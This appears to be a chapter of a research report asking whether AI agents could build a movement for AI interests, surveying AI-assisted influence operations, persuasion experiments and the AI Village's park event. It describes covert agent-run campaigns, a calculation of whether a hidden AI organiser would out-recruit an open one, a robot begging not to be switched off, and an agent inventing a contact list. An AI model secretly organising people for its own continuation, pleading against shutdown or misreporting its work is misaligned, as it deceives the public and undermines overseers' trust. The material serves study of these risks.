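The Internet Research Agency needed a large budget to pose as Americans. AI can now do much of that work more cheaply, and since 2025 AI companies, social media platforms and journalists have exposed many operations that used AI. Most of these operations reached hardly anyone. The most successful got misleading stories into the press on two continents and reportedly fooled schools into holding events. No published case involves a group that an operation founded and real people then kept going, although few operators seem to have wanted one.

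### Measuring how far a campaign spreads

Investigators often compare influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution in 2020. Nimmo now investigates such operations for OpenAI. The scale has six categories:

1. **Category One:** the material stays within one community on one platform.
2. **Category Two:** it appears on several platforms without catching on, or it reaches other communities on a single platform.
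3. **Category Three:** real people in several communities pick it up on several platforms.
4. **Category Four:** it leaves social media, and mainstream news outlets report it.
5. **Category Five:** politicians, celebrities or other prominent people amplify it.
6. **Category Six:** it leads to a change of policy or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

The Internet Research Agency's rallies would probably qualify for Category Six, since people turned up in the street.

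The difference between Categories Two and Three is whether real people respond. OpenAI put the public side of an operation, Vague Focus, at the low end of Category Two because it posted on several platforms but few real people seemed to share its material. One of its X accounts had 17,000 followers, but the operators had probably taken over the account along with its followers, since it dated from 2014, had started under another name and had been silent for years. OpenAI put a Russian operation, Stop News, in Category Three in 2024 because some real people were engaging with it, mainly at organisations described as its "information partners".

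A campaign can reach a high category without winning supporters. A false story that a senator repeats on television would reach Category Five even if nobody acted on it. Forty people who met every week to campaign for AI rights might never get past Category One, although they would meet most of the conditions for a real movement.

### Fake Americans against data centres

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned. Both probably originated in China.

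OpenAI named the first group "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They used ChatGPT to write short comments and draw cartoons claiming that AI data centres were raising ordinary families' electricity bills. Accounts posing as Americans posted this material alongside links to genuine news stories.

The same operators also tried to influence one real speaker. They posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States and had ChatGPT write messages to a YouTuber, encouraging a former Chinese police officer to talk about American policy failures. OpenAI thought this tactic was new but did not report that it worked.

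The second group, "Tech and Tariffs", produced comments and cartoons that attacked American tariffs and technological dominance. Connected accounts falsely claimed that their ChatGPT data had leaked. Most of the posts OpenAI found got little or no visible engagement, and the leak story never spread beyond X. OpenAI put this campaign in Category One. CyberScoop reported that the other campaign was in Category Two, so that was presumably the data-centre campaign, which used several platforms.

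Americans were already protesting against data centres, some at the risk of arrest. The operators joined that dispute, much as the Internet Research Agency had joined arguments about race. CyberScoop points out that OpenAI is not neutral, since it has been raising money to build data centres. But OpenAI did not claim that foreign propaganda was behind the opposition.

In late August, X said it had found about 200,000 fake accounts, which it suspected were Chinese. Only about 200 of them had been posting about American AI and energy policy. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* notes that X gave no details about who ran the accounts, how many people saw the posts, or what the rest of the accounts were doing. Without these details, we can't tell how much of the network was AI-run or whether it achieved anything.

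Renée DiResta, who spent years analysing such networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory, warns against reading much into the number of accounts. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, DiResta (2026) recalls six Chinese and Iranian networks that Twitter removed before the 2022 American midterm elections. The networks produced 705,864 posts. One got 31,303 engagements, but 592,333 (84%) got no likes. These networks were active before ChatGPT existed, but their main problem was that hardly anyone noticed their posts, and writing more of them would not have solved it.

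### Fake institutions

Operators have done better when they created what looked like an institution. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. Its website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts and ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. OpenAI checked 36 of the articles linked to the institute's experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, sometimes with the wrong author's name.

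ChatGPT played a fairly small part in this. The operators, who were very likely in Russia, mainly used it to write posts promoting the website and replies to real writers on Substack. The website's articles did not come from ChatGPT. Typical posts got few views, though the operation's channels on the messaging service Telegram generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category Three.

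A few real people in Israel also appear to have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions. OpenAI could not determine what connected them to the operators. If they believed in the institute, they might have been the closest it had to sincere supporters.

In October, OpenAI exposed a more ambitious operation, which it calls Dark Clark in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The operators, also in Russia, worked across Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Lautman (2026) writes in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that OpenAI put Dark Clark in Category Five and had never before reported disrupting an operation at that level.

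In Peru, the operators posed as education officials and told schools in Lima to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom Moscow uses to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. The operators told their superiors that some schools had done so and sent back photographs. They also claimed to have placed stories about the events in the Peruvian and Polish press, as supposed proof that Ukraine was exporting extremism. Disinfo Digest's *„Dark Clark”. Piskorski, Braun i rosyjska prowokacja* (2026) describes one such article, published in Poland in July. One story drew a response from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

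Some of this comes only from the operators, who were unreliable. OpenAI found that they had used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, in some of which they exaggerated successes or took credit for events that would have happened anyway. The Internet Research Agency had also made exaggerated claims about its Florida rallies. But OpenAI did confirm that the articles about the school events appeared.

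Dark Clark's operators also hired researchers in Latin America, under the name Mia Clark, for a "Social Research Center" that supposedly studied relations between India and the region. The centre published more than 60 articles, many of them original work. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the researchers seem to have worked in good faith, without knowing that their employer was Russian.

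This case comes closer than any other here to a lasting organisation of real people, and it shows that a hidden founder can recruit people and keep them working. But the researchers were employees, and nothing suggests that they shared the operators' hostility to Ukraine. The schools were obeying what looked like an official instruction, not acting out of support for the cause.

The operators of Bogus Bylines, an Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed in the same report, tried two approaches. They invented seven journalists and pitched articles to editors under those names, and they produced batches of social media comments in English and Persian. The comments attracted few likes, views or replies, but the invented journalists got nearly 100 articles published or republished between July 2025 and October 2026 in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The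 Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that their output rose after the war between the United States and Iran began in 2026.

Not all of an outlet's followers will have read any particular article, so the real audience was probably much smaller. Even so, the operators seem to have done better by persuading a few editors, whose outlets already had readers, than by addressing the public directly. They used ChatGPT to polish both the articles and the pitches.

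OpenAI thought that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making parts of the work easier.

### Anthropic's cases

Anthropic published its own set of cases in September. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Four of its influence cases bear on fake movements:

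- In Kenya, an operation produced posts that imitated grassroots support. Anthropic put it in Category One.
- In Malaysia, a platform controlled about 1,000 accounts and reached Category Two.
- An operation aligned with the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group, impersonated an activist. It also reached Category Two.
- An operation directed from the United Arab Emirates worked through a front NGO and reached Category Three.

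The Kenyan operation, which most resembles what people usually fear from AI astroturfing, got the lowest rating of the four, and the front organisation got the highest. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but OpenAI's cases suggest the same one. An organisation, unlike a crowd of commenters, gives journalists and officials someone to deal with.

The same report describes hackers whose AI agents collected login tokens from the systems of more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, doing nearly all the work themselves. Agents can therefore carry out a long and complicated operation with little help. But an influence campaign has to find people who care about its message, whereas hackers succeed once they get into the system.

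### Campaigns that agents ran

In most of these cases, people ran the campaign and AI helped with the writing. *The New York Times* reported in September 2026 on several campaigns in which AI agents did much more. According to the Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation, American intelligence agencies and security experts traced these campaigns to state-backed groups in China and Iran and to two private Israeli firms.

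The operators used Chinese AI models that anyone can download and modify. According to American officials, agents built on these models opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled the profiles with false information about politics, and coordinated what the accounts said. The officials called this one of the first times that agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of such a campaign, though people still chose the campaigns' goals.

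Those agents were what this report calls AI orchestrators, and they worked on people's instructions. They show that an AI system no longer needs a person to write or schedule each post.

The results were much less impressive, and officials considered the campaigns crude. The best figures come from IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group. Its co-founder, Maor Sellek, said the company had bought 10,000 social media accounts and handed them to agents, but only about 1,000 of them worked. The agents commented on posts to increase engagement, but Sellek said they were not very successful.

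IntelEye denies running influence campaigns and says it was testing how people could misuse the model. The agents posted both for and against the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, which would fit a test, although the Internet Research Agency also worked on both sides of an argument. If IntelEye was only running a test, its agents' poor results are weaker evidence of what a determined campaign could do.

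Other firms may be preparing something similar. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) described leaked documents suggesting that GoLaxy, a Chinese company, was using AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. But such documents are better evidence of a company's plans, or of its sales pitch, than of its achievements.

The table compares the cases with the most detail. The last column gives a category where one is available.

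| Case | Who ran it | What AI did | What people did | Accounts and reach | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Bandwagon | Probably a Chinese company with government clients | Wrote comments, drew cartoons | Chose topics and personas | No meaningful spread beyond its own activity | Probably Two |
| Tech and Tariffs | Probably people working in support of the Chinese state | Wrote comments, drew cartoons | Set the themes | Little or no engagement, on one platform | One |
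| X's removal | Suspected Chinese operators | Unknown | Unknown | About 200,000 accounts, 200 of them on AI; reach unknown | – |
| International Burke Institute | Operators in Russia | Wrote promotional posts and replies | Built a website of mostly copied articles | Few views per post; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers | Low Three |
| Dark Clark | Operators in Russia | Translated, drafted fake documents, wrote reports | Hired staff did research; schools reportedly held events | Press in Peru and Poland; a politician's response | Five |
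| Bogus Bylines | Operators in Iran | Improved articles and pitches, wrote comments | Editors published the articles | Seven fake journalists, nearly 100 articles | – |
| IntelEye | Israeli firm, which calls it a test | Ran the accounts and commented | Bought the accounts | 10,000 accounts, about 1,000 working; little success | – |

Dark Clark spread furthest and relied most on real people. The two campaigns with the most accounts achieved the least.

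### Can a swarm fake a consensus?

In a January 2026 article in *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues argue that past failures are a poor guide to future campaigns. Older bot networks repeated the same messages under central control, which made them easy to ignore and fairly easy to detect. A swarm of AI agents with lasting identities and memories could adapt to how people respond, with little supervision. The agents could also join many separate communities and seem to have reached the same opinion independently.

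This matters because people reasonably treat agreement as evidence. If ten strangers in different places say that a restaurant made them ill, the restaurant is probably at fault, but ten complaints written by one person are no stronger evidence than one. A synthetic consensus hides the fact that its messages come from one source, and it could change what people regard as normal even if no single message persuaded them.

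For this to happen, one controller has to run many believable personas, real people have to see them, and those people have to change their views as a result. The Malaysian platform and the agent-run campaigns suggest operators can already run many personas at once. The personas may be getting more believable too. Kyle Crichton, a researcher at Georgetown University, told the *Times* that agents can blend in and look more like human users.

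Most known campaigns seem to have attracted little attention. The Iranian operators' comments got little response, and the Burke Institute's posts got few views. A campaign with few likes or replies could still have affected opinion, because a person who scrolls past twenty comments may form an impression of what everyone thinks without responding to any of them. IntelEye's agents, for example, commented on posts that may already have had an audience. But none of these cases includes a measurement of what people believed before and after they saw the posts, so there is no direct evidence that a synthetic consensus changed minds.

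Fake supporters probably make a much bigger difference in a small debate than in a large one. Suppose that 6 of the 20 people in an online discussion support legal rights for AI systems. Nine fake supporters would turn that minority into an apparent majority of 15 to 14. A national debate with a million real posts and the same split would require more than 400,000 fake posts. AI rights is still a minor topic that people mostly discuss in small groups, so a false majority would be easier to create on that topic than on immigration or taxes. But members of small groups tend to know one another, and nine enthusiastic strangers might make them suspicious.

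Chatbots can also make a false claim seem independently confirmed. In October 2026 a video, probably made with AI and linked to Russia, falsely accused James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate in Texas, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated false claims from the video. Someone who saw the video and checked it with a chatbot could have mistaken the answer for a second source.

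These cases are only a weak test of the swarm argument, because most operators used AI as a writing assistant. The agent-run campaigns are a better test, but there is little public evidence that their personas built relationships with people over months. Schroeder and colleagues mainly warn about systems that could do so, and they also propose defences, including better detection of coordinated accounts. So far, the cases are much better evidence that large swarms are possible than that they work.

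### What the companies can't see, or don't publish

Most of this evidence comes from companies reporting on the misuse of their own products. They decide which cases to publish, and OpenAI and Anthropic also decide which category to put each case in. A company has reason to show that it catches wrongdoers, and perhaps that it catches them before they do much harm. OpenAI had a further interest in the June report because the campaigns attacked the company and the data centres it depends on.

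Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. If even those mostly stayed in the lower categories, the typical operation Anthropic catches probably achieves less.

Other omissions could make AI-run campaigns look weaker than they are. A company can monitor its own service, but not models that operators download and run on their own computers, as the agent-run campaigns did. OpenAI has reported that Chinese "cyber special operations" emphasise such models. Anthropic found no one using its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, for influence operations, so the published cases show what people achieved with weaker systems. A campaign run by a frontier model might do better.

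Outsiders used to be able to check some of these claims because platforms often shared data from the accounts they removed. From 2019 to 2024, DiResta's group at Stanford published more than 70 analyses of such networks. According to DiResta, a platform's technical data might show that a network operated from China, but not who ran it or whether it accomplished anything. In August, X publicly announced a removal of this kind for the first time in years. It gave a total but not the details needed to judge what the accounts did.

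Removal doesn't always end an operation either. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes the return of a campaign, apparently run by a marketing company, that OpenAI had exposed a year earlier. The campaign's operators chose to revive it, whereas a movement would need supporters who revived it on their own.

### What AI has made cheap

In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) separates three things that people often confuse in discussions of AI and propaganda. For a movement, production would mean making and spreading its messages, persuasion changing what people think, and power getting people or institutions to act.

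AI has clearly made propaganda cheap to produce. Operators who write in Russian, Persian or Chinese can now get readable English at almost no cost, along with cartoons, personas and reports for their superiors. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a study by the research firm Graphika, found that AI had increased the speed and scale of production, but its subtitle describes the material as "AI slop". Researchers had expected the propaganda to get better as well as more plentiful. Running the accounts is also getting cheaper, now that agents can do it.

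There is much less evidence on whether these campaigns persuade people. DiResta accepts that AI can improve the quality of covert campaigns as well as their quantity, but considers it an open question whether they influence public opinion. Some operators may not be trying to influence it. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) introduces a Clemson University study that followed invented stories about the Ukrainian president from social media into Google searches. On this view, Russian operations now mostly try to change what people talk about. That could help a campaign for AI interests early on, when few people have thought about the subject. But the campaign would still be at the start of the path to participation that Klandermans and Oegema described, and most of the loss of potential supporters would be still to come.

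Dark Clark had a little power. Schools reportedly held events, newspapers published articles, and some of its false claims spread widely enough that officials had to deny them. But AI directly supplied hardly any of that power. The operators used the authority of Lima's education officials and the audiences of real newspapers, and they paid their researchers. A campaign for AI interests could copy some of this, but people who act because they think an official told them to are likely to stop when they learn that no official did.

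None of these operations promoted AI interests, and the two that dealt most directly with AI opposed building data centres. So nobody has yet seen an agent-run campaign try to win support for AI systems. The cases show that an AI orchestrator could afford to contact a great many people, but they give no example of one that gained sincere supporters, let alone supporters with ties to one another who carried on by themselves.

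## Can AI agents win people's trust?

AI-run campaigns have won few supporters so far, even though AI systems can be persuasive. In experiments, they change opinions more effectively than trained people do, and they can get strangers to sign petitions and give money away. But a movement also needs people who trust a group enough to follow it for months, including months when little happens. People can change their minds in ten minutes or donate a pound once without that kind of trust, so these results are only indirect evidence that an AI orchestrator could keep a movement going.

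### Changing opinions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in Britain with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the partner was a person or an AI system.

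The human partners included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did. The AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

Coaching the debaters against the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The gap disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' pace and message length, about 50 words every minute and a half. Without these limits, the AI wrote messages of nearly 300 words almost instantly and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 under the limits. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

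An AI agent posing as a person would have to give up much of this advantage, since nobody can type 300 words in a second, but it would still argue about as well as a coached champion.

The effects mostly faded. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 rated the same policies five to ten months after their conversations. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. If one conversation persuaded someone to join a movement, something else would have to keep them involved.

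It may also be harder for AI systems to strengthen people's views than to weaken them. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers instructed an AI system to do one or the other in conversation. The attempts to weaken views reduced people's confidence in them for up to 21 days, but there was no sign that the attempts to strengthen views increased it. A movement mostly needs to strengthen its members' views, because they already agree with it.

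### Getting people to act once

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues had 18 canvassers and an AI system, Claude Opus 4.6, try to persuade people to give Save the Children some of a £1 bonus. They paid the canvassers £140 an hour and hired them from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with people who had a neutral chat, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more and those who talked to the AI gave about 21p more.

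The AI system raised more than three times as much extra money as the canvassers, but much of its lead came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI. When the same people received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

An overlapping team tested something closer to activism in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). AI systems asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates. Conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

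The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were different from those that produced the most signatures. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while most of the extra signatures came from existing supporters. These results resemble Klandermans' distinction between winning agreement and getting people to act, and they suggest that AI agents could help with both, at least for causes that already have sympathisers.

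All these participants were paid to have the conversation, and most people would probably decline it outside an experiment. *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese technology site's summary of a feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI. If those 73 responded as the petition signers did, approaching 8,000 people would produce about 14 extra signatures. An AI agent can approach that many people cheaply, so this isn't hopeless, but the effect is far smaller than in the laboratory. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that if these systems were as persuasive in ordinary life as in experiments, campaigns and intelligence agencies would already be getting visible results from them.

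### Eight weeks of covert argument

A chatbot that people already use could slip political arguments into conversations about other things. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

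Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

This difference doesn't show that secrecy itself mattered. The covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to arise, and people may not bring up economic policy very often. It also had to keep its arguments incidental, while an open persuader can use the whole conversation to make many claims, which seems to be what makes AI systems persuasive. The open conversation also came last, so its effect probably had less time to fade.

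Hiding a purpose is also different from hiding an identity. The AI systems that beat the debaters never said they were AI, but they openly argued for a position. An agent that pretends to be human while campaigning for AI rights in plain view might persuade people quite well, but one that people use for recipes and spreadsheets would probably win few supporters by trying to convert them without their noticing.

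A very small effect could matter at a large scale. One percentage point across 50 million users would amount to half a million people, but they would not know one another or realize they had something in common.

### Does it help to say "I am an AI"?

Telling people that an argument comes from an AI barely changes how persuasive it is, according to *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). More than 1,500 Americans took part, and the messages moved their views by almost 10 points (Hedrih, 2026, *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*). Most participants believed the labels, so disbelief doesn't explain why the labels had so little effect.

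Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found the same in live conversations and also tested a fuller disclosure. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that was working for a campaign. The chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. A third group saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to conceal its aim. In that group the effect fell to 6.3 points, and people found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it.

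In every group, 98 to 99% of people already knew they were talking to a chatbot, which may be why the label had no effect.

An honest AI orchestrator might not put people off as much as the third disclosure did. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr revealed the chatbot's aim and its instruction to hide that aim together, so they can't tell which put people off. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a separate experiment on conspiracy theories, researchers simply told people that the AI would try to persuade them, and this did not detectably weaken the AI's effect. But the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a loss of about 6 points, so the two results may conflict less than they seem to. People may also accept correction on facts more readily than pressure on policy.

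People's trust in the organisation behind an AI is more fragile than the AI's power to persuade them. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to imagine a campaign contacting them about an issue they cared about. When the campaigner was an AI chatbot rather than a human, people found the contact less acceptable, trusted the organisation less, and were more likely to expect to avoid the campaign in future. They also reacted more negatively to openly persuasive contact, whether it came from a human or an AI. Participants were judging descriptions, and a pleasant real conversation might have made them less negative. But most people would also first learn of an AI-led movement through a description.

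People can also trust an AI more than a person without being more influenced by it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed with an adviser how much of a possible £97 prize to give to charity. They rated the AI adviser as much more trustworthy than the human ones, yet they gave £25.80 on average after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. The differences in donations were small enough to be due to chance.

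People probably liked the AI adviser partly because it went along with them. It affirmed what they wanted to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and people who thought their adviser agreed with them also found it less manipulative. An AI organiser can't always be so agreeable, because at some point it has to ask people to give up a Saturday, and it might then lose some of the trust that people place in chatbots.

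### When the AI has something to gain

In most of these experiments the AI argued for a cause in which it had no stake, and people seem to count that in its favour. Stanford University's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* (2025) describes experiments in which participants read identical arguments against their own views. Those who thought an AI had written the argument were more receptive than those who thought a person had. Zakary Tormala, one of the researchers, attributes this to a belief that AI is well informed, unbiased and not trying to persuade anyone.

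An AI system that asked for its own continued operation would lose at least the last two of those advantages. Some evidence from shopping suggests that people would judge it less favorably. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) cites a finding by Farmer and Harding that explicit signs of a profit motive can reduce what people will pay for products that an AI recommends, relative to those that a person recommends. Unlike a seller's profit motive, though, a plea for survival can arouse sympathy as well as suspicion.

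An older experiment, *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, tested such a plea with a small humanoid robot. People spent time with the robot and then had to decide whether to switch it off. The robot begged 43 of them to leave it on, and 13 did. The researchers theorized that an unexpected objection makes a machine seem autonomous, and therefore more like a living thing with wishes. So a self-interested plea can work on some people, at least when they lose nothing by complying and the robot is in front of them.

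AI systems can also raise people's concern for digital beings in general. In an online experiment with about 400 Americans, GPT-4o argued over four rounds that harming a simulated human mind would be as wrong as harming a person. Ratings of the badness of such harm rose from 44 to 57 out of 100, though some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. GPT-4o was arguing on behalf of hypothetical copies of human minds, not itself. A campaign might do better with arguments about digital beings in general than with an AI's pleas to be saved, but listeners could still discount those arguments if they noticed that the AI would benefit.

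### Trust in a companion

In nearly all of this research, the AI addresses strangers, but many people have talked to the same chatbot for months. Using a chatbot seems to make people more comfortable with relying on one. *Tailored to you* (2026), a longitudinal study, found that participants became more willing to say that seeking care and friendship from chatbots is acceptable. But participants whose chatbot had a memory ended up less accepting of seeking advice or care from chatbots than the control group. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), 22 people talked for a month with a chatbot designed to seem human. Their average agreement that an AI could be a friend rose only from 2.73 to 3.05, and a few of the sceptics became more sceptical.

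Whether people do what a companion asks is harder to establish. Harvard University's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) describes companion apps whose chatbots respond to a goodbye with emotional pressure, such as pleading with the user not to leave. All six tactics the researchers tested kept people talking longer. But a few extra messages are a tiny concession, and some people may have stayed out of curiosity or annoyance. Some users with spiral personas went much further and posted their chatbots' manifestos, perhaps at the chatbots' request.

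Affection for a chatbot doesn't always turn into support for AI interests. In interviews for *Digital Companionship* (2025), people who used the chatbot app Replika for company were more open to AI rights than most ChatGPT users. But about half of all those interviewed thought of such rights mainly as a way to protect people, for instance from the moral effects of abusing a machine. The #Keep4o campaign, too, was mostly about users' interests.

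People who use AI companions are thus plausible first supporters, and perhaps very loyal ones, but they may be poor recruiters. Movements recruit largely through existing social ties, and someone who turned to a chatbot out of loneliness may have few people to bring.

### Would that trust extend to strangers?

Members of a movement need to trust one another. Suppose a woman has confided in a chatbot for a year, and it tells her about a group that campaigns for AI systems. She may go along because she trusts the chatbot's judgement. But a human friend who invited her would usually have met the other members, would be there with her, and would be embarrassed if they turned out to be cranks. The chatbot can describe the members but can't vouch for them in that way.

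Her trust is also in one particular character. Another member may be devoted to a different persona, or to a rival company's model, and think hers is a poor imitation. Researchers don't seem to have tested whether people who trust their own chatbot also trust other people who love theirs. The #Keep4o users did find one another, but they shared a grievance and a hashtag, and didn't need a chatbot to introduce them.

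People may not even believe that the strangers are human. Maier and colleagues told participants whether they would be talking to a person or an AI, and promised them that the study involved no deception. Everyone who talked to the AI believed it was an AI, but only 64% of those who talked to a person believed it was a person. People would presumably be more suspicious of online supporters of AI rights, since an AI system would have an obvious reason to invent them.

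### Organising openly or in secret

If an AI orchestrator discloses that it is an AI, the label alone probably won't weaken its arguments, but many people will refuse to talk to it and some will distrust any organisation it runs. If it hides that it is an AI, it avoids these reactions until someone finds out.

The longer a movement lasts, the more likely a hidden organiser is to be exposed. For a rough calculation, suppose openness halves recruitment, which is the size of the loss when Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed everything. An open organiser then recruits 50 people for every 100 that a hidden one does. Suppose also that exposure drives away all of the hidden organiser's supporters and that nobody leaves for other reasons. If the chance of exposure is 5% a month, the secret has a 29% chance of lasting two years (0.95^24), so the hidden organiser would have an average of 29 supporters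 left, compared with the open one's 50. At 2% a month, it would have 62. The break-even point is a little under 3% a month.

Nobody knows the real rates, and they would depend on the group. The CIA kept its funding of American students secret for about 15 years. But a movement needs secrecy for as long as it lasts, not just for the few weeks that a single decision requires, and every new member is another person who might notice something.

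Exposure would also harm others besides the group that was exposed. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people talked to a manipulative AI agent, and some of them were warned about its tactics. The warnings sharply reduced their belief that it meant well. After the researchers told everyone the agent's real aim, trust in AI generally had fallen among both warned and unwarned participants. An AI agent caught secretly campaigning for AI rights could therefore damage its own case, in addition to the harm that exposed astroturfing does to honest organisations.

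Beliefs that rest on falsehoods may not last either. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems could increase belief in conspiracy theories, and that people who heard arguments for a theory then trusted AI more than those who heard arguments against it. Later corrections reversed the increase in belief.

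Still, many supporters may not care who started the movement. The Houston counterprotester who learned of the Russian involvement did not care, and people who believe that AI systems have interests should be even less troubled by an AI founder. To them, it might look like an oppressed group finally speaking for itself. UFAIR already names a chatbot persona as a co-founder.

This is a good reason to doubt that discovery would always end the movement. It is a weaker reason for an AI founder to hide what it is, because most people who wouldn't mind an AI founder would presumably have joined if it had been open. Secrecy adds only the members who would have refused an AI's invitation but stay after learning the truth, though there could be quite a few of them. The Hong Kong students who first marched for money and came back with friends show that people's reasons for staying can differ from their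 reasons for coming. But those students knew about the payment when they first marched, so nobody had deceived them about why they were there.

The trust of developers and courts also matters, as well as that of supporters. If a developer or a court learned that an AI system had secretly organised the campaign for its own continued operation, the discovery would be a new reason to refuse the request, even if the people making it were sincere.

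## Could AI agents bring people together in person?

An AI agent that has won someone's trust online still has to get them to show up in person. On 18 June 2025, 23 people came to a park in San Francisco to hear a story written by AI agents. The experiment's organisers call it the first event organised by AI. The agents had aimed for 100 people, and they needed human help at nearly every stage.

### Twenty-three people in a park

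The agents belonged to the AI Village, an experiment in which several AI models each have a computer with internet access and share a chat that the public can join. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, the staff let four of them choose their own goal, and they wanted to write an interactive story. When the staff hinted that this was rather unambitious, the agents took a suggestion from Twitter and added a plan to celebrate the story with 100 people in person.

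AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a day-by-day log that an AI model summarised, records 33 days from the start on 15 May to the event. The agents ran for about two hours a day, so they had at most 66 hours, or less than two working weeks.

The agents spent much of that time looking for a venue. OpenAI's o3 took charge of the search and invented a budget for it. Over 26 days, the agents together sent eight emails to venues. One venue quoted $7,500, but they had no money. Several public buildings required permits, nonprofit status or more notice. A free library room in Oakland closed at 5:30 p.m., but the event was to start at 7 p.m. The agents couldn't make phone calls, so a visitor to the chat offered to call for them. Eventually the staff told them to stop searching and pick a public park without getting a permit.

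Then o3 mentioned a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. Another agent, Claude Sonnet 3.7, took this as an instruction and created an empty file with a matching name. The agents recorded the list in their memories and spent four days trying to recover it, while several people told them it had never existed. A human committee can make a similar mistake, but someone on it would probably remember whether they had met any of the 93 people. This would be a serious fault in a movement, because an organiser has to know which supporters are real.

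Two days before the event, the agents found eight genuine sign-ups on their form, but they still had nobody to read the story aloud. Sonnet asked for a volunteer on Twitter, where it had over 400 followers, and Larissa Schiavo replied.

Schiavo had been working with Eleos AI Research, an organisation that studies whether AI systems could be conscious or deserve rights. But she says in *PRIMARY HOPE* that she helped mostly out of curiosity. She wasn't certain that language models have any welfare to protect. She also thought it might be useful to have a record of people responding in good faith to small requests from AI agents.

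The title of her essay comes from the agents' chat, where they called her their "PRIMARY HOPE" after waiting 17 minutes for her reply. The phrase flattered her, although she tries hard not to treat AI systems as people. She then sent three emails, which the agents didn't answer because they were offline. The slides arrived at 6:08 p.m. on the day of the event, less than an hour before it started, with a QR code that didn't work.

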